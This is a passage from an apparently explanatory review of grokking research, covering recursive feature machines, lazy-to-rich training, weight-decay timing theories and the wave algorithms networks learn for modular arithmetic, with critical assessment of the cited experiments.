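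The RFM result is much weaker evidence about the delay. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added ridge regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted function small, to slow the RFM down and make the change in its matrix visible. Without the penalty, the RFM reached 100 per cent accuracy within one iteration. Each iteration also solves the regression from scratch, so the number of iterations doesn't obviously correspond to a number of gradient descent steps. An explanation of grokking has to account for how long a network takes, and the RFM can't settle that because its pace depends on the added penalty.

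The network experiment has no control with frozen features. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that a network with more than 553 hidden units could fit every photograph by training only its last layer, so fitting the data doesn't require feature learning. But they don't report how well such a network would do on the test images. Without that figure, the experiment can't show that the late rise needs feature learning in this network, though it seems likely.

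The shortage of trucks also affects the starting accuracy. Planes make up 90 per cent of the training photographs but half of the test set, so a model that always answered "plane" would score 50 per cent. If the ordinary kernel machine classified every plane correctly, its score of 55.8 per cent means it recognised only about 12 per cent of the trucks. Part of the later improvement could then come from removing a bias towards the larger class. Repeating the experiment with a balanced training set would show how much of the improvement remains.

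The more serious difficulty is that the experiment counts reliance on a spurious feature as generalisation. The star doesn't make a vehicle a truck, but the network's score rises because the test images carry the same marking. A network that used only the star could score 100 per cent without having learned anything about trucks. If the experimenters had swapped the two markings in the test images, that network would have scored zero. Nam and colleagues' experiment with labels encoded in ten pixels comes close to this test, and the fully trained network did badly in it.

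Late feature learning can thus produce a late rise in test accuracy, but the feature here is a shortcut. In Power and colleagues' task, the unseen entries had no marker giving the answer, so the transformer had to find a pattern that held across the whole table. *Emergence in non-neural models* applies the RFM to modular arithmetic, which is a better test of whether the same mechanism can discover a rule.

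### Retraining on 2 per cent of the pixels

For lottery tickets, Radhakrishnan and colleagues ranked the pixels of CelebA photographs by their diagonal entries in a trained network's first-layer NFM. They kept the top 2 per cent, blanked out the rest and trained a new network of the same design. In the kernel version, they kept the pixels whose diagonal entries in the RFM's matrix exceeded a fixed threshold and fitted an ordinary kernel machine to them. Accuracy rose on all six tasks, by 2.6 points on average.

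| Task | Pixels kept (%) | RFM, all pixels: accuracy (%) | Kernel machine, kept pixels: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.42 | 90.92 | 94.06 |
| Moustache | 1.66 | 88.15 | 91.32 |
| Goatee | 3.40 | 89.40 | 91.19 |
| Eyebrows | 1.44 | 74.36 | 78.11 |
| Rosy cheeks | 2.43 | 86.66 | 88.72 |
| Smiling | 1.76 | 89.62 | 91.24 |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues call the sparsity of these matrices direct evidence for the lottery ticket hypothesis. This is true in a loose sense, because removing a pixel removes every first-layer weight attached to it, so the smaller network is a sparse version of the larger one.

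But the lottery ticket hypothesis is about particular weights. A winning ticket is a subnetwork that matches the full network when trained from its original or early weights, but the retrained networks here started from new random weights. The result would be the same if the original weights had no special value. The pruning also leaves the later layers dense, whereas the usual procedure for finding tickets removes individual weights throughout the network. The kernel version has no initial weights to preserve, so it can't test this part of the hypothesis either.

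The table does show that a few pixels are enough for these tasks and that gradients are a good way to find them. Statisticians would call this variable selection. The final model in each row is a kernel machine with fixed features, so once the pixels have been chosen, it needs no further feature learning to beat the RFM. It would be useful to know how well this model does on pixels chosen at random, or on those most correlated with the label. Testing the ticket hypothesis itself would require training two networks on the same pixels, one from the original weights and one from fresh weights. If the original weights matter, the first network should do better.

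### What amplification explains

The paper's cleanest comparison between fixed and learned features used a regression task that was not one of the four puzzles. The label was x₁x₂ when x₄ was positive and x₃ when x₄ was negative, so only four of the inputs mattered. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks of different depths on 1,000 examples and compared them with the fixed NTKs of infinitely wide networks of the same depth. They then used the first-layer NFM of each trained network as the matrix M in the corresponding NTK.

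With one hidden layer, the network explained 42 per cent of the variance in the test labels, the fixed NTK 39 per cent and the NTK with the network's NFM 50 per cent. With five hidden layers, the figures were 70, 36 and 77 per cent. Adding the network's NFM to the fixed kernel therefore more than closed the gap with the network, which was 3 percentage points at one layer and 34 at five. Reweighting the inputs can provide most of the benefit of feature learning, at least when the label depends on a few input coordinates.

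A task with real photographs gave a similar result. In the Street View House Numbers dataset, a photograph may show several digits, and the model has to name the central one. Networks and RFMs both gave more weight to the central columns of the image, where that digit appears, and both beat an ordinary kernel machine by more than 10 percentage points.

The same operation picks out the star on the trucks and the eyes in the lipstick task. The AGOP depends only on the training inputs and the fitted predictor, so it doesn't reflect whether a cue will hold on other data. In the linear example, two rounds of updates shrink the weight on x₂ from 0.2 to about 0.004. This helps if x₂ is noise that happened to match the labels in a small training set. But if x₁ is missing from the test data, leaving only x₂, the model's output falls from 0.2y to about 0.004y, and a little noise in the inputs can reverse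 the answer.

The unifying claim is worth keeping for simplicity bias, spurious features and some cases of delayed generalisation. In these, the first fit is biased towards a cue, feature learning strengthens that bias, and test accuracy rises or falls depending on whether the cue holds in the test data. Lottery tickets fit less well, because selecting inputs doesn't settle whether the original weights matter.

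The evidence is also narrower than the claim. In all four demonstrations, the useful pixels stay in the same place from image to image: half of a joined picture, a corner, or a part of the face in aligned photographs. A first-layer matrix is well suited to finding such cues. It would be much less informative about a truck that can appear anywhere in the frame, because a network may have to recognise the truck through features in its later layers.

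If the amplification account is right, accuracy on images with swapped markings should fall during the 120 epochs in which accuracy on correctly marked images rises. The star experiment could test this directly. A network that was also getting better at recognising trucks would be less affected by the swap.

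## Does grokking occur when a network starts to learn features late?

The star experiment showed that a change in a kernel can raise test accuracy after a model has fitted its training data, but not why a network would change its features so late. According to the lazy-to-rich account of grokking, a network that starts in the lazy regime first fits its training data with the features it had at initialisation. If those features suit the task poorly, the network memorises the examples without learning the rule, and test performance stays poor. Training then slowly changes the features until they support the rule.

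Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, give three conditions for late feature learning to produce grokking. The network has to start lazy, so that its features change slowly at first. The labels have to be poorly aligned with the leading eigenvectors of the initial NTK, so that a fit with the initial features doesn't generalise. The training set has to be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that test loss follows training loss from the start.

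### A quadratic task for a linear-minded kernel

To test these conditions, Kumar and colleagues used a regression problem small enough to analyse. Each input x has d independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1/d, and the label is y = ½(β·x)² for a fixed direction β. The network is

f(x) = (α/N)[φ(w₁·x) + … + φ(w_N·x)], with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

Training changes only the w's. The laziness parameter α multiplies the output, and ε controls how well the starting kernel suits quadratic functions such as the label.

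A kernel machine learns some patterns more easily than others. Gradient descent fits each of the kernel's independent patterns, called eigenfunctions, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. In a wide network of this kind, the initial NTK has eigenvalue 1/d for linear functions of the input and 2ε²/d² for products of two different coordinates. With d = 100 and ε = 1, these are 0.01 and 0.0002, so gradient descent fits linear functions fifty times faster. A kernel machine needs roughly 1/0.0002 = 5,000 examples to learn the quadratic pattern, while the number needed by a network that learns features grows only in proportion to d. Between those two amounts of data, the network can generalise, but only by changing its features.

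Expanding φ shows what has to change:

f(x) = α w̄·x + (αε/2) xᵀMx.

Here w̄ is the average of the wᵢ, and M is the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ, which is the first-layer NFM divided by N. To reproduce the label, the network needs w̄ = 0 and M proportional to ββᵀ. At the start, M is close to the identity, so the quadratic part weights all directions about equally.

In a run that grokked, test loss first rose because the network was fitting the training labels partly with the linear term, and a linear function can match quadratic labels only by fitting chance patterns in the training sample. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, M began to align with ββᵀ, the linear term shrank, and test loss fell. These runs used plain gradient descent without weight decay.

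Kumar and colleagues then varied each condition. Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small α removed it. At very large α, the network stayed close to the kernel solution and its final test loss was poor. Lowering ε also lengthened the delay but improved the final test loss, because a network with worse initial features had to learn better ones. With 50 training examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 it generalised without a delay.

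Kumar and colleagues also kept α fixed and replaced the labels with eigenvectors of the initial NTK matrix, ranked by eigenvalue. With the top-ranked eigenvector as the label, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised. The theory predicts this order, but they found by experiment where in the ranking grokking occurs. They say they have no sharp formula for the amount of data or the training time at which a network moves from memorising to grokking.

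### Separating laziness from weight norm

Liu and colleagues induced grokking in a handwritten-digit network by making its initial weights larger, which changed both laziness and weight norm. But adjusting α changes laziness without changing the initial weights. When Kumar and colleagues reduced α to 0.0001 in the same network, the delay disappeared, even though the initial weight norm was as large as before.

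Grokking doesn't require a falling weight norm either. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network of 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using 90 per cent of the pairs and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm rose. The norm also rose in the polynomial task. Grokking therefore isn't always a move towards smaller weights, though weight decay may still drive it in other cases.

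The evidence is weaker for transformers. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with weight decay, lowering α to 0.15 removed the delay. But the loss of the ordinary transformer, which still grokked, soon diverged from that of its linearised version, so the transformer wasn't in the lazy regime for the whole plateau. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalisation.

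Kumar and colleagues also found that weight decay and laziness can offset each other in this transformer. With α = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1, the delay was long. Raising weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. They suggest that weight decay pushes a network out of the lazy regime because it shrinks every weight without preserving the balance that keeps the NTK constant.

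### What moves the weights after the fit?

With the squared loss and no weight decay, the gradient is zero once every training output equals its label. The weights then stop changing, so the features can't improve. Features can improve late in training only if some training error remains or something else, such as weight decay, is still changing the weights.

This helps explain a disagreement about regression. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir write in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) that, as far as they know, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues report that it does in their polynomial task. Both can be true if, by grokking, Boursier and colleagues mean improvement after a perfect fit. In the polynomial task, training loss was low when the features began to align, but some error must have remained to move the weights.

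Boursier and colleagues prove that training with weight decay separates into two phases as the decay strength λ goes to zero. The weights first follow the path they would take without weight decay, until they reach a surface of solutions that fit the data equally well. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift along this surface in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. The theorem assumes a smooth loss, a bounded path and a well-behaved surface of solutions.

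In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues trained a model to complete a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries, with λ = 0.001. Training loss fell to near zero at about time 1. From about time 100, all but three of the reconstruction's singular values began to shrink, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the true matrix. A two-layer ReLU network showed a similar delay when fitting ten points from a simple curve, though the theorem doesn't cover this network because its loss isn't smooth.

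The theorem is about optimisation and doesn't guarantee that test loss will fall. For example, the network f(x) = abx fits a single training example with x = 1 and y = 1 perfectly whenever ab = 1. Starting from a = 4 and b = ¼, very weak weight decay moves the weights towards a = b = 1. Their squared norm, a² + b², which is also the NTK at x = 1, falls from about 16.1 to 2. But the network computes f(x) = x before and after, apart from a tiny shrinkage, so its test loss barely changes. Grokking also requires the solution with smaller weights to generalise better.

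Lyu and colleagues had earlier tied the two phases more closely to laziness in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2024). They studied homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by k multiplies the output by k^D for some fixed D. They proved that, with large initial weights and small weight decay, such a network first reaches a solution like a kernel machine's and later approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that fit the data. As Boursier and colleagues point out, the proof takes the initial scale to infinity and weight decay to zero at linked rates. It shows that the network gets close to such a point at some late time, but it doesn't describe the slow drift or what happens afterwards.

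In *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), Mohamadi and colleagues explain why the late solution to modular addition should generalise better. They show that the early kernel regime can need many more examples than a feature-learning solution whose weights stay within a bound. When the input gives each number as an abstract symbol, the pairs (3, 4) and (2, 5) have the same sum but no symbol in common, while (3, 4) and (3, 5) share a symbol but have different sums. A kernel that measures similarity by shared symbols groups the wrong pairs together, so the network needs features that reflect the addition rule.

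As Xu, Vardi and Safran noted in 2026, no rigorous analysis had yet connected grokking in neural networks to the transition from lazy to rich training. Their proof covers both the early fit and the late improvement, but only for regression on fixed features. A complete theory for neural networks would have to show that the initial features generalise badly, that training changes them after the network fits the training data, and that the new features lower test error after a predictable delay.

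### The error that weight decay leaves behind

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) offers a quantitative theory of this delay. It starts from the fact that weight decay prevents a network from fitting its labels exactly. The small remaining error, or residual, continues to change the NTK after training accuracy has reached 100 per cent.

Let r = f − y be the residuals on the training data, and let λ be the strength of weight decay relative to the data loss ½‖r‖². Write J for the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights w, so that the NTK on the training data is K = JJᵀ. Gradient flow gives

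dw/dt = −Jᵀr − λw, and therefore dr/dt = −Kr − λJw.

For a homogeneous network of degree D, Euler's identity gives Jw = Df, which equals D(r + y). Substituting this gives

dr/dt = −(K + DλI)r − Dλy.

If K stays fixed, the residual settles where the right-hand side is zero. In a direction in which K has eigenvalue Λ, the share of the label that remains unfitted is

Dλ/(Λ + Dλ).

A bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer has D = 2. If λ = 0.01, the residual is 0.02/1.02, or about 2 per cent, of the label's component in a direction with Λ = 1, and 0.02/0.03, or about 67 per cent, in a direction with Λ = 0.01. The residual is therefore largest, relative to the label, in the directions that the current features represent worst. Training accuracy can still be perfect, because it requires only that the correct class have the largest output.

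The λ in this formula differs from the value passed to the optimiser. In one of Pracher and colleagues' experiments, averaging the loss over examples and output classes made the data term so small that an optimiser setting of 0.000025 corresponded to λ = 2.88.

The next step is to show how a residual can strengthen the NTK. In the network f(x) = abx with one example at x = 1, the kernel is K = a² + b², and gradient flow with weight decay gives

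dK/dt = −4ab·r − 2λK.

If the label is positive and the output is positive but too small, ab is positive and r is negative, so the first term makes K grow. If the label is positive but the output is negative, ab is negative and r is still negative, so the first term makes K shrink. Weight decay shrinks K through the second term.

Pracher and colleagues use a similar equation for one task-relevant direction in a larger network:

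dΛ/dt ≈ −cr − 2λΛ.

Here r is the residual in that direction, and c is a coupling that plays the role of 4ab. If the residual settles quickly to its value for the current kernel, substituting that value gives

dΛ/dt ≈ 2λ[cy/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ].

The direction gets stronger as long as the first term in the brackets exceeds the second. The factor of 2λ outside the brackets makes this growth slow when weight decay is weak. In training steps, the delay is proportional to

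1/(learning rate × weight decay),

where weight decay is now the optimiser's setting. Halving either one should roughly double the delay. As Λ grows, more of the corresponding part of the label appears in the network's output. Test accuracy can then rise sharply even though Λ grows smoothly, if many test examples change to the correct class at about the same value of Λ.

The first step is a theorem for a fixed kernel, but the link to kernel growth depends on several approximations. Pracher and colleagues assume that one direction evolves almost independently of the others, and that c changes slowly and is positive, which doesn't follow from homogeneity. They also assume squared loss and full-batch gradient flow, and they use a threshold on Λ to represent good test performance instead of deriving it.

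The assumption that the residual settles quickly is least reliable for the weakest directions. The residual settles at a rate of Λ + 2λ, while weight decay acts on the kernel at a rate of 2λ. In the example above, these rates are 1.02 and 0.02 when Λ = 1, but 0.03 and 0.02 when Λ = 0.01. The slow equation can therefore be least accurate for the directions with the largest relative residuals.

### Testing the predicted delay

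To test the theory, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 networks, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays. Each had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and learned addition modulo 23 from 368 of the 529 pairs. After 24,000 steps, they sorted the networks by whether accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on the training pairs and on the held-out pairs.

Networks with a small product of learning rate and weight decay only memorised. Networks with a larger product generalised, but those with too much weight decay could not fit even the training data. Among the networks that generalised, the step at which held-out accuracy first reached 10 per cent scaled as predicted. One of them, with learning rate 2.36 and weight decay 0.000118, reached 90 per cent accuracy on the held-out pairs after 8,300 steps.

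A grid of 1,890 one-block transformers, with 42 learning rates and 45 weight decays, had a similar layout after 60,000 steps. The time to reach 80 per cent held-out accuracy followed the same scaling, even though the transformer isn't homogeneous and so the exact residual formula doesn't apply to it. The grids cover many training settings but only one task, one data split and one model seed. A network also needs only high final accuracy on both sets of pairs to be labelled "grokking", so the label can include networks that generalised without a long delay.

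The boundaries in the MLP grid are less of an advance prediction than the scaling, because Pracher and colleagues derived the shape of the boundary between memorising and generalising but fitted its position to the results. Taken literally, the fitted numbers mean that Λ grows by only about 0.03 per cent before the network generalises, and a further factor of about 25 is needed to get the timing right. Pracher and colleagues treat these numbers as effective values rather than measurements of how much the NTK grew.

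The timing also doesn't establish that feature learning caused the delay. Weight decay removes unhelpful components from a linear model's weights on the same timescale, so models with fixed features can also have a delay proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay). Kumar and colleagues described a similar result, in which ten times the weight decay gave about a tenth of the delay. They counted it as support for their account, but it supports the fixed-feature explanation equally well.

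The same scaling makes some of the experiments with α harder to interpret. Multiplying the output by α speeds up early training by α², so Kumar and colleagues recommend dividing the learning rate by α² to compensate. In a run with weight decay, this makes the expected delay proportional to α² divided by the weight decay. If their transformer runs followed this rule, that ratio was 0.25 in the first run, 0.05 when they raised weight decay, and 0.39 when they also raised α. The delay was long in the first run, absent in the second and long in the third, so differences in how fast weight decay acts could explain the pattern without any change of regime. This objection doesn't apply to the polynomial task, which has no weight decay.

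Direct measurements of the kernel are better evidence for late feature learning. Pracher and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 97 and averaged its NTK over examples with the same answer. Periodic patterns related to modular addition grew stronger in this average between steps 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time. This change can't happen in a model with fixed features, but the evidence is still only a correlation.

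### Making features change sooner

If late feature learning causes the delay in grokking, promoting feature learning earlier should shorten the delay. Pracher and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of networks learning addition modulo 97. The two networks in each pair had the same initial weights and data. For the first 3,000 steps, one was also trained with a penalty that pulled its NTK, averaged by answer, towards that of a previously trained teacher network. After that, both trained on the ordinary objective alone.

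The networks that had received the penalty reached 50 per cent held-out accuracy after 13,528 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. Within pairs, the network that had received the penalty was on average 1.5 times as fast. Since the penalty ended long before most of the improvement, its early effect on the network must have lasted. But the teacher's kernel contains information about which answers are related, so the experiment shows that moving towards useful features helps, not that feature change in general does. Matching a kernel with the same eigenvalues but scrambled answers would help to separate the effect of useful features from that of feature change in general.

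*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) describes GrokAlign, a method that needs no teacher. GrokAlign penalises the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. For a network without biases, the penalty is the average squared size of the Jacobian over the training examples. This equals the sum of the diagonal entries of the AGOP, if the AGOP includes the gradients of all the outputs. One can estimate the penalty by adding a little noise to each input and measuring how much the output changes.

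GrokAlign relies on the fact that a bias-free ReLU network computes f(x) = Jₓx, where Jₓ is its Jacobian at x. Any part of Jₓ that acts only on directions perpendicular to x has no effect on the output at x, so fitting the label does not directly remove it. The penalty does remove it, which leaves the network sensitive mainly to the direction of the training example x. Walker and colleagues link this alignment to movement in the NTK and argue that encouraging it should make feature learning happen earlier.

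In tests on fully connected networks, with ten random initialisations for each of five tasks, GrokAlign reduced the average number of epochs needed to grok every task. All the reductions were statistically significant.

| Task | Ordinary training (epochs) | GrokAlign (epochs) | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| XOR | 148 | 97 | 1.5 |
| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 101 | 19.8 |
| Handwritten digits, cross-entropy loss | 2,070 | 329 | 6.3 |
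| Handwritten digits, squared loss | 7,630 | 1,170 | 6.5 |
| Modular addition | 265 | 166 | 1.6 |

Two other methods for speeding up grokking were less consistent. Grokfast, which amplifies certain signals in the gradients, gave no significant speed-up on any of the five tasks. OrthoGrad, which constrains the direction of the gradients, was 8.3 times faster than ordinary training on sparse parity, but no network trained with it grokked on modular addition.

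The GrokAlign results show that a general penalty can shorten the delay considerably, but the reason is less clear. Penalising the Jacobian also makes the function smoother, which could improve generalisation even if the features changed no sooner. Measuring the NTK in the same runs would show whether the penalty makes it change earlier by as many epochs as it makes test accuracy rise earlier. The speed-ups are also measured in epochs, which each take more computation with the penalty.

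Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, change the size of the training steps instead. When a network's output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its weights, a given update has less effect if the weights are large, and the effective learning rate for gradient descent is the ordinary learning rate divided by the squared weight norm. Lyle and colleagues return each layer's weights to their initial norm after an update, and raise the learning rate again when the network needs to learn new features.

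Lyle and colleagues applied this to a one-block transformer learning addition modulo 117 from 20 per cent of the pairs. Almost all of their networks fitted the training pairs nearly perfectly, usually within 1,000 steps. They report that raising the effective learning rate could induce grokking at any point in training. The learning rates that did so also made the hidden features change faster. They measured this by tracking changes in the similarities between examples and in which units were active.

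Because the method holds the weight norm fixed, a fall in the norm can't explain why these networks generalised. But the larger steps change the output layer as well as the hidden features. Freezing the hidden layers just before raising the learning rate would show whether the network still groks without further feature learning.

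## What features appear when a model groks modular arithmetic?

Modular addition is simple enough that researchers can write down the features a network has learned by the end of training and look for them in earlier checkpoints. This lets them check whether the features form suddenly, when test accuracy rises, or gradually, while accuracy is still flat.

### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo 5 keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so 3 + 4 = 2. Angles can represent this addition if the numbers 0 to 4 are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, which puts 3 at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. Their angles add up to 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144, the position of 2.

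A network can do the same with cosines and sines. Write θ_a for the angle of a. Then

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b,

and a similar identity gives the sine. The network can give each possible answer c the score cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is largest when c is correct.

As a runs from 0 to 4, cos θ_a traces one wave. Placing the numbers 144 degrees apart gives a second wave with twice the frequency. For 3 + 4, the two waves produce these scores:

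| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Both waves give the correct answer a score of 1, but they give their highest wrong scores to different answers. Adding the scores therefore raises the correct answer's lead over the closest wrong answer from 0.69 to 2.5. Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is large, because any single frequency then gives some wrong answer a score close to 1 (0.998 for modulus 113).

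The two inputs have to use the same frequency. If a used intervals of 72 degrees and b used intervals of 144, then 3 + 4 would land at 72 degrees and 4 + 3 at 0, even though the two sums are equal.

### Waves in a trained transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the pairs. The network soon fitted its training pairs but generalised only after about 10,000 epochs. By the end of training it relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula built from waves of a single frequency. A weighted sum of five cosine scores, one per frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs.

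A network may contain waves without using them, so Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent.

They then repeated the test on checkpoints from earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept, so it shows how well the wave solution works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it shows how much the network still depends on memorised answers.

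For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training data and the restricted loss stayed high. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses were flat, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose as the network replaced memorised answers with a solution built from waves. Test loss dropped sharply only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

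A late rise in test accuracy therefore doesn't mean that feature learning started late. In this network, the useful features had been forming for about 8,000 epochs, and part of the delay came from removing the old solution. But both measures depend on knowing which five frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't predict when the transition would happen.

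Networks also differ in how many frequencies they use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, fully connected networks with one hidden layer used about half as many frequencies as the modulus, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. A measure that tracks grokking on one operation may also fail on another. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), the best measure for addition was how far the weights concentrated on a few frequencies, while the best for multiplication was whether the waves leaned towards cosines or sines.

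### Grokking without gradient descent

Weight decay, training error and features all change together in a transformer, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues removed most of these complications by using an RFM, which needs no gradient descent. An RFM alternates between fitting a kernel machine and reshaping its kernel with the AGOP.

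They trained RFMs on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Each number was encoded as a list of 61 entries with a single 1, which gave no information about the order of the numbers. The RFMs fit the training data exactly at every iteration, so training loss was always zero. For about the first eight iterations, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss was flat. Accuracy then rose to 100 per cent within a few iterations. The loss on the correct answer's output alone followed the same course, so averaging over the 61 outputs had not hidden any early progress.

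As in the star experiment, only the feature matrix M changed between iterations, so that change must have caused the rise. Falling training loss and shrinking network weights can't explain it, because the RFM had neither.

### Stripes in the feature matrix

M has four blocks of 61 by 61 entries, and by the end they had a simple structure. The two diagonal blocks, which compare first inputs with first inputs and second inputs with second inputs, had one value along the diagonal and another everywhere else. The off-diagonal blocks, C and its transpose, compare the first input of one pair with the second input of another. C was close to circulant. In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front, so the entry in row i and column j depends only on j − i and the matrix looks striped.

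A small case shows why stripes help. Write h(j − i) for the entries of C, use the quadratic kernel (xᵀMx′)², and leave out the diagonal blocks for simplicity. The similarity between (a, b) and (a′, b′) is

[h(a′ − b) + h(a − b′)]².

If the two pairs have the same sum, a′ − b equals a − b′, so the two terms are equal and reinforce each other. For example, suppose we work modulo 5, with h(1) = −1, h(2) = 1 and the other entries zero. The pairs (3, 4) and (1, 1) both sum to 2, and their similarity is (1 + 1)² = 4. The pairs (3, 4) and (1, 2) have different sums, and their similarity is (1 − 1)² = 0. Over the whole table, the average similarity is 1.6 for pairs with the same sum and 0.6 for pairs with different sums. If M were the identity, two different pairs with the same sum would have zero similarity.

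Stripes and waves are closely related because multiplying a wave by a circulant matrix changes only its height and position, not its frequency. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a quadratic kernel machine with suitable circulant blocks computes exactly the wave algorithm, using every frequency. Their proof assumes training on the whole table and uses a separate feature matrix for each answer, whereas the RFM learns a single matrix from part of the table.

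For multiplication, the matrix had no visible pattern at first, and the stripes appeared only after the numbers were reordered by their exponents as powers of a single number. Modulo 5, for example, the successive powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so 3 × 4 is 2³ × 2² = 2⁵, which equals 2. This ordering works because multiplying the numbers adds their exponents. On tasks where number theory doesn't supply such an ordering, researchers could easily fail to recognise a good feature.

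### Supplying the stripes by hand

The stripes might still be a by-product of solving the task. Any model that gives answer c the score x₀y_c + x₁y_(c−1) + …, where x and y are the two input lists, has an AGOP with circulant off-diagonal blocks, however the model was produced. To test whether the stripes help, Mallinar and colleagues filled the first column of C with random numbers, shifted it to make the other columns, and transformed the inputs with the resulting matrix. An ordinary Gaussian kernel machine trained on these inputs learned addition and multiplication, and did better than the RFMs that learned their own matrices.

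The same transformation helped neural networks. When trained on 17.5 per cent of the pairs, networks given the transformed inputs reached 100 per cent test accuracy within several hundred epochs, with little delay, while networks given the ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000 epochs.

This is strong evidence that the right features are enough for generalisation. A kernel machine doesn't need to learn features if someone who knows the task supplies them. The numbers in the random stripes carry no information, but their arrangement encodes the fact that raising a by one and lowering b by one leaves the sum unchanged. The RFM learns this arrangement from an incomplete table.

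Mallinar and colleagues tracked feature learning with two measures. Circulant deviation adds up the variation along each wrapped diagonal of the block and divides it by the sum of the squared entries, so it is zero for a perfectly circulant block. AGOP alignment is the cosine similarity between the current AGOP and the final one. Both measures improved steadily while test loss was flat.

AGOP alignment can be computed for any task, but only after training has finished. It also ends at 1 in every run, even one that never generalises. A steady rise therefore shows that the features changed gradually, but the final test accuracy is needed to tell whether they improved.

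Networks with one hidden layer of squared units developed the same stripes. The correlation between their first-layer NFM and the square root of the AGOP ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 across the four operations. The task doesn't require this resemblance. A model could solve it by placing each number on a single circle, which would give an AGOP of rank 4, but neither the RFMs nor the networks learned that solution.

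Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a shift from lazy to rich training can't be a general explanation of grokking, because features in the RFM improve from the start. Their argument holds for the RFM but is weaker for networks. Their networks trained for only 50 epochs, with hidden progress lasting 5 to 10 epochs, which is weak evidence about plateaus of thousands of epochs. The RFM also keeps updating its features after fitting the training data perfectly, which a network can't do without regularisation. In one set of networks trained by plain stochastic gradient descent, test accuracy fell short of 100 per cent without regularisation. Adding either weight decay or a penalty on the sum of the AGOP's diagonal produced grokking.

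### Training sets that hide the rule

An RFM can fail at modular addition even when trained on almost the whole addition table. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin trained one with a Gaussian kernel on every pair modulo 61 except the 61 doubles, such as (3, 3). Its accuracy on the doubles was 0 per cent. When they moved one randomly chosen pair from the training set to the test set, test accuracy rose to 98 per cent.

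The original training set contained (b, a) whenever it contained (a, b), and the RFM's feature matrix came to encode only this symmetry. The symmetry lets the model infer the answer for (4, 3) from (3, 4), but a double such as (4, 4) is its own mirror image, so the model learned nothing about it from other pairs. Removing one pair at random breaks the symmetry, but accuracy stayed near zero when pairs were removed together with their mirror images, which preserves it. Random removals helped the quadratic kernel less, and its accuracy reached only 91 per cent after 200 of them.

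Tomàs and colleagues also used the features to predict individual answers. They started an RFM from a matrix that encoded only the swap and trained it on a random half of the table modulo 29. If training could not move the RFM away from this starting point, it should answer a test pair correctly only when the pair's mirror image was in the training set. The prediction was correct for every test pair.

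These results connect features to performance more precisely than most work on grokking does, but they concern what a model can generalise to, not how long it takes. A random training set is very unlikely to have this kind of symmetry. Even with symmetric data, starting the RFM from the matrix for a different reflection restored full accuracy on the doubles. Tomàs and colleagues leave open whether neural networks fail in the same way.

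### Why gradient descent selects waves

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why training finds waves by deriving them from the statistics of the training data. If the data contain the whole table, knowing a alone gives no information about the answer, because every answer occurs once for each a. The useful statistic is the joint distribution of b and the answer for a given a, in which the answer is b shifted by a places. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, so waves are common eigenvectors of all these shifts.

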